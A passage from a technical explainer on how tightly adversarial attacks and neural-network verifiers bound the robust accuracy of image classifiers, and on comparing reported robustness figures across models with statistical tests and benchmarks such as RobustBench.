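The number of images can't explain a drop of 40 points, since even a random sample of 5,000 would have a margin of error of only 1.4 points. The paper's supplement contains a more direct test. AutoAttack would have taken months on the full million images, so Xie and colleagues compared it with other attacks on a random subset of CC1M. That subset had only a few thousand images but gave nearly the same results as the full million. PMA gave a relative robustness of 16.5% to 18.0% on the subset, about as low as on the full collection. Its scores were 3.34 to 12.06 points below PGD's on the subset and 3.56 to 11.86 points below on the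 full collection.

The size of that subset is slightly uncertain. The paper gives it as 10,000 images, but 44 of the 45 percentage scores in the table have an even second decimal digit, as one would expect with 5,000. Either way, the sampling margin is about one percentage point or less.

The drop must therefore come mainly from the kind of images used. Many web pictures probably show none of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, or several at once. The model must still assign a label, and a small perturbation can easily change it when two labels are nearly tied. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the low scores don't show that the models' robust accuracy on ImageNet was wrong. But they do show that changing the source of images can move the result by far more than the sampling margin, which accounts only for chance in drawing images from one source.

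## How close the bound is to the true value

Running more attacks can lower a reported robust accuracy, but it can't show that the true value is above zero. Showing that requires a proof that some of the images that survived the attacks are robust.

### Certified accuracy

A certificate is a proof that an image is robust, meaning that no allowed perturbation makes the model misclassify it. A verifier is a program that searches for certificates, and certified accuracy is the share of test images for which it finds one. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy because the verifier may not find a certificate for every robust image.

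In the earlier example, 540 of 1,000 images survive an attack. Suppose a verifier proves that 400 of those 540 are robust and reaches no answer on the other 140.

| Result | Images | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, with or without the attack | 460 | no |
| Certified | 400 | yes |
| Undecided | 140 | unknown |

If P images have certificates and U are undecided, then

$$\frac{P}{N}\;\le\;\text{RA}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\frac{P+U}{N}$$

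Here the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 54%. The 14-point gap is the share of images for which the attack found no adversarial example and the verifier could not prove robustness. The range is valid only if the attack and the verifier used the same network, images and threat model.

### Exact verification

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed the true robust accuracy of several small networks. They wrote the search for an adversarial example as a mixed-integer program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve these problems exactly, given enough time.

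The ReLUs are the only part of these networks that isn't linear. For a ReLU with input x and output y, the verifier first finds limits l and u such that l ≤ x ≤ u under every allowed perturbation. If l is at least 0, the ReLU always passes its input through, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases a linear rule can replace it. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is "unstable", and the verifier adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

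$$y\ge x,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad y\le u\,a$$

The second and fourth constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the first and third force y to equal x when a = 1. The verifier then adds the constraint that some wrong label scores higher than the correct one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the pixel values among them form an adversarial example. If it shows that no such values exist, the image is robust.

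Tjeng and colleagues call a verifier complete if it can decide every image given enough time. Their verifier saves time by calculating rough limits for all the ReLUs and refining only those that still look unstable. On one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, at an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.1, an average of 121 ReLUs per image were unstable, and the solver didn't have to search through cases for at least half the images. Each image took 3.5 seconds on average, and the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

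The table converts their error rates on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets (10,000 images each) to accuracies. "Certified training" means training that lowers a provable limit on the worst-case loss. The verifier also finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, so the upper bound has two columns.

| Network | ℓ∞ threshold | Upper bound, PGD | Upper bound, verifier | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
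| MNIST, certified training, 4,804 ReLUs | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% |
| MNIST, certified training, 4,804 ReLUs | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% |
| MNIST, certified training, 48,064 ReLUs | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.88% | 75.81% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 400 ReLUs | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 90.26% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 4,804 ReLUs | 0.1 | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% |
| MNIST, certified training for another verifier, 500 ReLUs | 0.1 | 88.49% | 85.64% | 69.19% |
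| CIFAR-10, certified training, 107,496 units | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% |

Where the last two columns agree, they give the true robust accuracy on those images. PGD's bound was 0.27 points too high in the first row and 9.76 points too high in the second, where it missed adversarial examples for 976 images. PGD was most likely to fail when an image's nearest adversarial example was almost as far away as the threshold allowed. The first two rows describe separately trained networks, so the larger threshold may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

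In the remaining rows, the verifier reached its 20-minute limit on some images. Certificates from other verifiers can settle some of these, since an image needs only one valid proof. For the 500-ReLU network, an older verifier had certified 372 images on which the new one ran out of time. Counting them raises certified accuracy from 69.19% to 72.91%.

### Bounds and branches

Incomplete verifiers are faster but may never reach an answer on some robust images. Many use bound propagation, which calculates limits on each layer's values from the limits on the previous layer's values.

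For example, suppose a network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x is any number between −1 and 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. The true maximum is 1, because x can't be positive and negative at once. If the label changes only when the output exceeds 1.5, the input is robust, but the bound of 2 can't prove it.

Branch-and-bound verification splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second term is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first term is 0 and the output is again at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so they prove robustness. A network with many unstable ReLUs may need an enormous number of cases, and if the verifier runs out of time, it marks the image as undecided.

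Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers solved linear programs to account fully for the splits. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) built the splits into bound propagation, which runs efficiently on graphics processors. Its method, β-CROWN, was up to a thousand times faster than branch-and-bound with linear programs. The verifier based on it won that year's international competition for neural network verification.

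### Recent intervals under the ℓ2 norm

β-CROWN works much less well for ℓ2 perturbations. Its limits on each value form a box, while the allowed ℓ2 perturbations form a ball. With 3,072 values, the corners of the smallest box around the ball are about 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's edge. A proof then has to cover a huge number of combinations that no allowed perturbation can produce.

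SDP-CROWN (2025) added an ellipsoid to the box, but the ellipsoid's axes had to line up with the coordinate axes. A network layer usually tilts and stretches the ball, so an ellipsoid aligned this way can be far too large for the result. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape in the calculation and combines it with branch-and-bound.

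The evaluation covered 14 networks, with a limit of 150 seconds per image. Every reported percentage is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests 200 images per network. The upper bounds come from PGD.

| Network | ℓ2 threshold | Upper bound, PGD | Certified, β-CROWN | Certified, new method | Undecided, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall, limited magnification | 0.3 | 84.5% | 16.5% | 84.5% | 0 points |
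| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, limited magnification | 8/255 | 72.5% | 6% | 70.5% | 2 points |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5% | 2.5% | 96.5% | 2 points |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5% | 24% | 61.5% | 14 points |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 12.5% | 49% | 14.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 12.5% | 42% | 11 points |

"Limited magnification" describes networks trained so that no layer can enlarge a small change very much. On all nine of these networks, the new interval was at most two points wide. Even a crude method does fairly well on them. It multiplies the largest magnification of each layer to get a limit L for the whole network, then checks whether a change of L × ε could close the gap between the scores. On the MNIST ConvSmall network, this method certified 77.5%, far more than β-CROWN, and took a tenth of a second per image. It certified nothing on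 the five networks without such training.

These intervals also have sampling error, which could be as large as seven points at each end with 200 images. The thresholds are also small, since 32/255 is about 0.125, a quarter of the usual ℓ2 threshold for CIFAR-10.

The true robust accuracy can lie anywhere between the certified accuracy and the attack's upper bound. On the MNIST CNN-small ADV network, PGD and β-CROWN left 96% of the images undecided, and the new method showed that nearly all of these were robust. PGD's bound was therefore almost exact, and the interval was wide only because β-CROWN had failed to certify those images. On the second network in the exact results, the best certified accuracy before the exact solution was 37.51% and PGD's bound was 60.78%. The true value was 51.02%, so about 58% of the undecided images were robust and the other 42% had adversarial examples.

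### Why the interval stays wide for large networks

A complete verifier's running time depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total number of ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs each but different training. The network with certified training had 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The adversarially trained network had 546 and took 136 seconds, even though the time limit cut off the hardest images.

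Certified training directly optimizes a network to be easy to verify, while adversarial training optimizes it only to resist the attack used in training, so nothing in the adversarial objective specifically keeps the ReLUs stable. The verifier could also rule out fewer wrong labels in advance for the adversarially trained network, an average of 3.1 out of nine compared with 6.6 for the certifiably trained one.

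The limits are looser for larger and deeper networks, because loose limits in one layer feed into the next. They also loosen as the threshold grows, because more ReLUs can change state. *E-Globe* (2026) tested bound-propagation methods on ten MNIST images and found that their limits became much looser when the ℓ∞ threshold rose from 0.01 to 0.1. Ten images are too few to estimate the size of this effect accurately, but Chiu and colleagues saw the same trend under ℓ2.

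Croce and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 2.9 million units, which is 27 times as large as the largest network in the exact results. If no verifier can handle a network, we know only that its true robust accuracy is between zero and the reported value.

Networks that are easy to verify can be much less accurate. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network with certified training is known to have a robust accuracy between 22.40% and 22.71%, but its clean accuracy is only 27.07%. At the same threshold, AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 44.04% on the robust accuracy of the standard adversarially trained model. That model is probably more robust, since years of attacks have failed to bring it close to 22%, but nobody has proved it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, also judged that certified defences hadn't yet reached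 the robustness of adversarial training.

### Certificates that don't hold

A certificate can be wrong even if the mathematics behind it is right. Many proofs assume the network uses exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Near 10, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.000001 apart. If a verifier proves that the correct label scores 10 and leads the next label by 0.0000001, rounding could produce a tie or reverse the order. The verifier also rounds its own calculations, and optimisation software usually accepts small violations of its constraints.

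A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every limit in the safe direction and allowing for the rounding in the network itself. Confirming an adversarial example doesn't require these steps, because running the network on it shows that the network misclassifies it.

Some published "lower bounds" aren't certificates at all. Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, estimate the ratio of robust to clean accuracy at threshold δ as

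$$\frac{W(0)-V(\delta)}{W(0)-V(0)}+o(\delta)$$

V(δ) is the average loss under the worst allowed perturbation, V(0) is the average loss on clean images, and W(0) is the average clean loss on misclassified images. If these are 1.4, 0.8 and 3.0, the main term is 1.6/2.2, or about 73%. The o(δ) term is an error that becomes negligible compared with δ as δ approaches zero, but the formula doesn't limit its size at a fixed threshold such as 8/255. The 73% is therefore a quick estimate, and the true ratio could be lower.

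### Convergence and large thresholds

When evaluators cannot compute certificates, they look for indirect signs that an attack is strong. One sign is convergence, where more rounds or restarts no longer lower robust accuracy. If robust accuracy is still falling, the bound is clearly not tight. Even after convergence, the bound may still be loose, because the attack's search may be unable to reach some adversarial examples.

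Croce and colleagues found a case where an attack stopped improving while its bound was still far too high. They attacked an MNIST network that had undergone certified training, using the first 500 test images and an ℓ2 threshold of 1.5. The Carlini-Wagner attack left 83.4% of the images correctly classified after both 10,000 and 100,000 iterations, but the linear-region attack left only 47.8%. The Carlini-Wagner bound was therefore at least 35 points too high.

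Evaluators can also check, as described earlier, that robust accuracy falls to zero at very large thresholds. On the same MNIST network at a threshold of 3.0, PGD with 10,000 starts reduced robust accuracy to 0%, but Carlini-Wagner reduced it only to 26.4%, which is clear evidence that Carlini-Wagner was missing adversarial examples.

PGD passed this check, but its bound was still loose at smaller thresholds. At a threshold of 1.5, its bound was 60.0%, about 12 points higher than the linear-region attack's. Adversarial examples are rarer at smaller thresholds, so a mediocre search that finds one for every image at a large threshold can miss them at a smaller one.

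### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues designed a more direct test of an attack. They modify the defended network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example, then see whether the attack finds one.

1. Create randomly perturbed copies of the image. Most are well inside the allowed set, and at least one is exactly on its edge.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original image and the inner copies, and another label to the copies on the edge.
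3. Check that the new layer labels all of them correctly. If it does, each copy on the edge is an adversarial example for the original image. If it doesn't, skip the image.
4. Run the attack from the defence's original evaluation on the modified network, and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also try about as many random perturbations as the attack makes queries. If the random perturbations succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to reveal much.

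The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test, and all 13 defences turned out to be much less robust than reported. In one case, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time because a programming error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After the error was fixed and the number of PGD rounds was raised from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example every time and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

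Defences that reject suspicious images need two versions of the test, because an attack could pass the ordinary version while ignoring the detector. The planted example is one the detector accepts in the ordinary version and one it rejects in the inverted version, where the attack has to find an image that triggers the detector. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version. The original attack on one such defence scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and lowered the reported robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

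The test wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. As a result, it corrected the model's mistake on some images that were already misclassified. The test can't detect this error because the modified network classifies every clean image correctly, so the predicted and correct labels are the same. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so even a weak attack could pass.

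Researchers can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the planted example, which leaves the attack less room for error. On one defence, this lowered the scores of PGD and APGD, while FAB kept a perfect score. The attacks ranked the same way on the real defence, where PGD left a robust accuracy of 32.32%, APGD 8.16% and FAB 0.71%.

However, a test that is too hard can fail an attack that would work well on the real defence. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these 13 defences also failed the test, though they scored better than the original attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that even stronger attacks may exist for some of these defences. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack's score with that of random guessing.

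An attack can pass this test and still give a loose bound, because the original network's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the one the researchers planted for a new last layer. The test is most useful when an attack fails it, because the evaluator then knows that the attack can miss adversarial examples on a very similar network.

### Comparing an attack with the best of a pool

AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks, scores each attack against the best results from a whole pool. For every image, it takes the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in the pool has found. These distances give the pool's best robustness curve, in the same way as a bundle of attacks. As Scionis and colleagues describe it, the Attack Optimality Index of attack a on one model is

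$$\text{AOI}(a)=\frac{A\,\varepsilon_0-S_a}{A\,\varepsilon_0-S_{\text{best}}}$$

A is the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the threshold at which the pool's best curve reaches zero. S_a is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and S_best is the area under the pool's best curve over the same range. An attack that matches the best curve everywhere scores 1.

Suppose a model classifies three clean images correctly, and the pool contains attacks A and B.

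| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | AOI, pool of A and B | AOI after adding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 64% | 17% |
| Attack B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 82% | 0% |
| Attack C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | | 100% |

With only A and B in the pool, B looks close to optimal. When attack C is added and finds much smaller perturbations, B's score drops to zero, although B itself hasn't changed. C scores 100%, but a later attack could find even smaller perturbations and lower C's score in the same way.

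The index is a good way to choose between attacks, and a low score proves that an attack's bound is loose. A high score is less conclusive, because the attacks in the pool may all share a weakness, such as relying on gradients. Benchmarks also average the index over many models, so an attack with a high average can do badly on a particular model.

### Limits that apply to every classifier

*E-Globe* uses "upper bound" differently, to mean a bound on the smallest lead that the correct label can have over a wrong one under any allowed perturbation. On the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, PGD's bounds on this lead were often more than 0.2 too high. These errors don't necessarily affect robust accuracy, which depends only on whether the lead becomes negative.

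Another kind of upper bound limits how robust any classifier can be on a given dataset. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives one from the overlap between two classes. If allowed perturbations can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same image, no classifier can be robust on both pictures, because it must give that image a single label.

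To get a limit for a whole dataset, pair up as many conflicting images as possible, using each image only once. Every pair costs at least one error. If there are ten cats and ten dogs and the largest possible set of conflicting pairs has three pairs, at least three of the 20 images must be errors. No classifier can then exceed 85% robust accuracy, however its designers train it. For two equally common classes, the general result is

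$$\text{lowest possible error}=\frac{1-C}{2}$$

C is an optimal transport cost, the smallest share of one class that any matching between the two classes leaves unpaired. In the example, seven of the ten cats are unpaired, so C is 0.7 and the minimum error is 15%. By the theorem, some classifier achieves this minimum, though there may be no known way to train it.

The lowest possible error is easy to calculate when each input is a single number and the two classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −2 and 2. Without an attacker, the best rule splits the inputs at zero and has an error of 2.3%. This is the Bayes error, the lowest possible error on clean data. An attacker who can move every input by 1 effectively brings the centres to −1 and 1, which raises the lowest possible error to 15.9%. If the attacker can move every input by 2, the centres meet and no classifier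 can do better than guessing.

Such a limit doesn't show how close an attack's bound is to a particular model's true robust accuracy. If the limit for a dataset is 85% and an attack gives an upper bound of 54% for a model, the true value can still be anything from zero to 54%. The limit is useful only when a reported robust accuracy exceeds it, because that figure must then be too high. The earlier example, in which an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.5 allows every CIFAR-10 image to be turned grey, gives a limit of this kind.

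Conflicts between test images should be rare at the usual CIFAR-10 threshold, which lets an attacker change each value by up to 8 steps. The attacker can make two images identical only if they differ by at most 16 steps in every one of their 3,072 values. A limit calculated from a finite set of images will therefore be close to 100%. The limit for all possible photographs could be lower, since a larger collection contains more near-matches.

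Bhagoji and colleagues compared their upper bounds with the robust accuracy of robustly trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks' accuracy fell further below the bounds as the perturbation threshold grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Class overlap in the study's data therefore can't explain most of the errors these networks make under attack.

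## When two reported numbers can be compared

Suppose attacks show that model A's robust accuracy is at most 50% and model B's is at most 60%. We can't tell from these bounds which model is more robust, because A's true value could be 49% and B's 20%, or the other way round.

To see what a ranking needs, write s for a model's reported robust accuracy and g for the gap between that figure and the true value. Then

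$$\text{RA}_B-\text{RA}_A \;=\; (s_B-s_A)\;-\;(g_B-g_A)$$

If the two bounds are equally tight, the gaps cancel and the reported difference is the true one. If B's gap is larger than A's, B is still the more robust model as long as the gaps differ by less than ten points. But evaluators almost never know the gaps, so a ranking based on two attacks depends on an assumption about them.

One model is provably more robust than another if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's upper bound. This is true of two CIFAR-10 models described earlier. At 8/255, a verifier certified 22.40% of the test images for the network with certified training. AutoAttack gave the k-winners-take-all model an upper bound of 18.50% at a threshold of 0.031, which also holds at 8/255 because that threshold is slightly larger. The certified network is therefore more robust at 8/255, even though its clean accuracy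 is much lower. Using the k-winners-take-all model's originally reported robust accuracy, 52.4%, would have reversed the ranking.

### Equal treatment and equal tightness

Using the same attack, threshold and images for both models seems fair, but the attack may work much better on one of them. Croce and colleagues attacked three MNIST networks on the same 500 images. At an ℓ2 threshold of 2.0, the reported robust accuracies were:

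| Attack | No defence | Trained against ℓ2 | Trained against ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.8% | 79.0% | 91.8% |
| PGD, 1 start | 10.6% | 69.8% | 81.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 0.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 2.8% | 67.2% | 53.6% |
| Linear-region attack | 0.2% | 68.0% | 3.2% |

Under DeepFool or PGD with one start, the upper bound on robust accuracy is more than 11 points higher for the ℓ∞-trained network than for the ℓ2-trained one, but under the linear-region attack it is almost 65 points lower. PGD with one start gave a bound close to the best attack's on the ℓ2-trained network, but 78 points above it on the ℓ∞-trained network. When Croce and Hein later ran FAB with 100 starts on the ℓ∞-trained network, only one of the 500 images withstood the attack. One image had also withstood the linear-region attack on the undefended network, so at this threshold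 there is no longer any evidence that ℓ∞ training helped.

Equally tight bounds are more plausible for two models with similar designs and training, especially if, for each model, several very different attacks give nearly the same figure. They are least plausible when one model contains a new component that might interfere with the attack.

### Ten rounds or two hundred

A small attack budget can also favour some models over others. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 42 vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. They ran PGD with an ℓ2 threshold of 0.25 on the same 994 images for every encoder, once with ten rounds and once with 200.

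When the attack ran for more than ten rounds, the share of images that survived fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for the encoder ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16. Any encoder that scored between 10.4% and 60.1% after ten rounds and then lost only two points would have overtaken ViT-B/16. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. The longer attack took 41 GPU hours instead of about two, which explains why people are tempted to stop at ten rounds.

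Each percentage is a share of the clean images that the encoder classified correctly, not of all 994. An image counts as surviving if the correct label still scores higher than the label that came second on the clean image, even if a third label now scores higher than both. When Huang and colleagues instead required the correct label to score higher than every other label, their main result barely changed.

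That result concerns which encoders will lose the most. The ten-round survival rate was no help: its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 means no relationship. A quantity that Huang and colleagues call drift did much better, at 0.811. Its definition uses four measurements on each image:

- M, the correct label's lead over the second label on the clean image
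- L, the largest fall in that lead that the gradient at the clean image predicts within the threshold
- D₁, the actual fall after one step of size ε along the gradient
- D, the fall after the full PGD attack

Drift is the extra fall that PGD achieves beyond the single step, measured in units of L:

$$\rho=\frac{D-D_1}{L}$$

If M = 10, L = 4, D₁ = 3 and D = 7, the drift is 1 and the correct label still leads by 3. A second image could have the same remaining lead with D₁ = 7 and a drift of zero. Both images count equally in the survival rate. PGD gained a lot on the first image by turning away from the initial gradient, and more rounds may well let it gain more. The extra rounds achieved nothing on the second image.

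Dividing by L matters because encoders produce scores on different scales. Without the division, the correlation drops to 0.580. Drift also worked on 11 encoders that Huang and colleagues had set aside (0.882) and under the ℓ∞ norm (0.819). But related encoders tend to behave alike, so the 42 are not independent, and a calculation that allows for this puts the main correlation between 0.42 and 0.95.

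If there is only enough computing time to run the long attack on 11 encoders, and the 11 with the highest drift are chosen, all 11 would be among the 17 that lose at least 20 points. Choosing by survival rate would find five of the 17, and choosing at random would find four or five on average.

Most of these encoders had no defence, and the threshold was a twelfth of the usual ImageNet value of 3.0. The measured robust accuracy of four adversarially robust encoders did not fall between ten and 200 rounds, but at such a small threshold their correct labels had a very large lead. The study therefore doesn't show how often a short attack misranks robust models at the usual threshold. Even 200 rounds were not always enough. Huang and colleagues ran 500 rounds on images that had survived 200 in five encoders. The longer attack succeeded on 27.9% of the images where drift was high and the first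 step had fallen well short of its predicted effect.

### Rejecting a candidate early

A short attack can still settle some comparisons. Scionis and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether a new model improves on an established one already tested with their full attack of 12,000 queries per image. The evaluator first attacks the new model with 4,000 queries per image. If its robustness curve is already below the established model's curve at every threshold, the evaluator rejects it and skips the other 8,000 queries. If the curves are close or cross, the evaluator continues the same run.

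The rule relies on the larger attack being a continuation of the smaller one. The larger attack keeps every perturbation already found, so the new model's curve cannot rise. In Scionis and colleagues' example, the candidate is C9 and the established model is C6, both tested under ℓ∞. At 8/255, C9 has a robust accuracy of 36.0% after 4,000 queries, while C6 has 66.7% after 12,000. When they ran the remaining queries on C9, its robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed at 36.0%.

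The same shortcut doesn't work for accepting a model. On ImageNet, at an ℓ1 threshold of 40, model I10 had a robust accuracy of 34.6% after the full attack. Model I3's robust accuracy was slightly higher after 4,000 queries, at 35.2%, but fell to 32.0% after 12,000.

Scionis and colleagues conclude from the example that C9 is less robust than C6 at every perturbation size. The rule shows only that C9 would get the lower score from this pool of attacks. C6's curve is also an upper bound, and the rule does not measure how far it lies above C6's true robust accuracy. The conclusion is probably right at 8/255, because C6's bound would have to be more than 30 points too high to reverse it, and AutoAttack gives each model nearly the same figure as the pool does.

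The rule could reject better models if the established model masks its gradients, because every attack in the pool uses gradients. Suppose the established model scores 70% but has a true robust accuracy of 5%, while a candidate scores 60% and has a true robust accuracy of 55%. The evaluator rejects the better model after 4,000 queries, and will also reject every later candidate that scores below 70%. The evaluator can reduce this risk by using some of the saved queries to run a gradient-free attack on the established model.

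### Results from different images

Two accuracies reported in the same paper can come from different sets of images. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for their ℓ∞ and ℓ1 results but 500 for ℓ2. One image therefore changes the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 and by 0.2 for ℓ2, and a model's ℓ2 accuracy may differ from its ℓ1 accuracy partly because the images differ.

The totals alone aren't enough to correct for this. If 600 of 1,000 images survive, the number of survivors among the first 500 could be anything from 100 to 500. In a random half, the survival rate would usually be within three percentage points of 60%.

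The problem is worse across papers. Schott and colleagues got the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations down to 35% at an ℓ2 threshold of 1.5, and Croce and colleagues got it down to 25.8%, which they describe as almost 10% lower. To check whether chance in the choice of images could explain the gap, treat the two sets as independent random samples. The standard error of the difference is

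$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times0.65}{n_1}+\frac{0.258\times0.742}{500}}$$

where n₁ is the number of images that Schott and colleagues attacked. Their 2018 paper doesn't give it, so we have to try several values.

| Assumed n₁ | Difference | 95% margin | Beyond sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 points | ±10.1 | no |
| 200 | 9.2 points | ±7.6 | yes |
| 500 | 9.2 points | ±5.7 | yes |
| 1,000 | 9.2 points | ±4.8 | yes |
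| 10,000 | 9.2 points | ±3.9 | yes |

The gap exceeds the margin if n₁ is at least about 125, so the linear-region attack is probably stronger on this network than the ten earlier attacks combined. The first 500 MNIST images come from the cleaner half of the test set and aren't a random sample. If cleaner digits are harder to attack, using them would have made the 25.8% too high, so the choice of images can't explain the gap.

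### Comparing image by image

The remedy is to keep only the images that both evaluations used and compare the outcomes in pairs. Suppose an evaluator runs the same attack on models A and B, using the same 500 images. A's robust accuracy is 54% and B's is 50%. These invented counts show two ways in which that could happen:

| Outcome | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models survive | 230 | 150 |
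| Only A survives | 40 | 120 |
| Only B survives | 20 | 100 |
| Neither survives | 210 | 130 |
| A's robust accuracy | 54% | 54% |
| B's robust accuracy | 50% | 50% |

If we ignore the pairing, the margin for the difference is about 6.2 points in both cases, so a lead of four points means little. McNemar's test uses the pairing. Images on which the models have the same outcome can't favour either of them, so the test looks only at the rest. If the two models were equally likely to survive the attack on a new image, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. With b images that only A survives and c that only B survives, the test computes

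$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and treats a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 as unlikely to be chance at the usual 5% level. In case 1, z is 20/√60, or 2.6. A split at least this uneven would happen about 1% of the time by chance. In case 2, z is 20/√220, or 1.3, which is unremarkable. The published totals are identical, so a reader who has only the totals can't tell which case applies.

Computing the coin-toss probability exactly is better when there are few disagreements. The probability that all disagreements favour the same model is 6.25% for five disagreements and 3.1% for six, so a lead of fewer than six images can never pass the test at the 5% level. Six images are 1.2 points on a sample of 500 and 0.06 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

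Wang's new last layer, discussed earlier, raised a CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy by ten images out of 2,500. That gain passes the exact test only if no more than 20 images changed outcome, which means at most 15 gained and five lost. Replacing the last layer could easily change more than 20.

The test concerns performance on new images, which is usually what matters when comparing two models. It can't correct for one upper bound being tighter than the other. A significant result means that the models' survival rates under this attack probably differ, but their true robust accuracies may still be in the opposite order. The test also compares only two particular trained networks. Showing that one training method is better than another requires several networks from each, because training the same design twice gives slightly different results. When Huang and colleagues compared two ways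 of making an encoder more robust, they averaged the results over four training runs.

When two attacks are run on the same model and the same images, the lower figure is the tighter bound, and no significance test is needed. Sampling error matters only for a claim that one attack is stronger on images in general. On the traffic-sign networks, the linear-region attack of Croce and colleagues gave the lowest figure outright in 11 of 15 comparisons, but in five of the 11 the margin was three images or fewer. Those five results tighten the bounds on these 500 images, but they are weak evidence about which attack to choose for other images.

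### Picking the best of many models

A team that tests many models on a small subset of the test images and publishes the best score tends to report too high a figure. The size of the error depends on how many models and images the team uses.

If k models are equally robust, the winner's score is too high on average by about

$$c_k\times\text{SE}\times\sqrt{1-r}$$

SE is the standard error of a single score, and c_k is the average of the largest of k random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. The correlation r measures how far the models' scores rise and fall together from one sample of images to another. With r = 0 and a robust accuracy of 50%, the average error in percentage points is:

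| Models compared | 500 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

If r is 0.75, the errors are half as large. The team can avoid the problem by choosing the model on one set of images and reporting its robust accuracy on another.

Choosing the highest score also favours models whose bounds are loose. Among many models with similar true robustness, the top scorer is likely to be one that the attack worked poorly against. More test images won't help, but a stronger attack on that model might.

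Picking the lowest result from many attacks is legitimate, by contrast, because it is still an upper bound for the attacked images.

### How RobustBench makes models comparable

RobustBench removes several of these problems by evaluating every model on a given list with the same version of AutoAttack, on the same images, with the same norm and nominally the same threshold.

The leaderboard also accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to their input, always give the same answer for the same input, and don't run an optimisation procedure each time they classify something. The first condition rules out the rounding defence described earlier, and the second rules out diffusion purification. These restrictions exclude designs on which AutoAttack is known to be unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the remaining upper bounds are equally tight.

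Schott and colleagues' MNIST classifier would fail the third condition. To classify one image, it tries 8,000 random starting points for each of the ten digits, then improves the best one with 50 rounds of gradient descent. At an ℓ2 threshold of 1.5, it had a robust accuracy of 80%, compared with 35% for the adversarially trained network. But attacks that follow exact gradients couldn't run on it, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it an unfair advantage. They tried to compensate with estimated gradients and an attack designed for their classifier. That attack left 85% of the images correctly classified. The two bounds, 45 points apart, therefore come from different sets of attacks.

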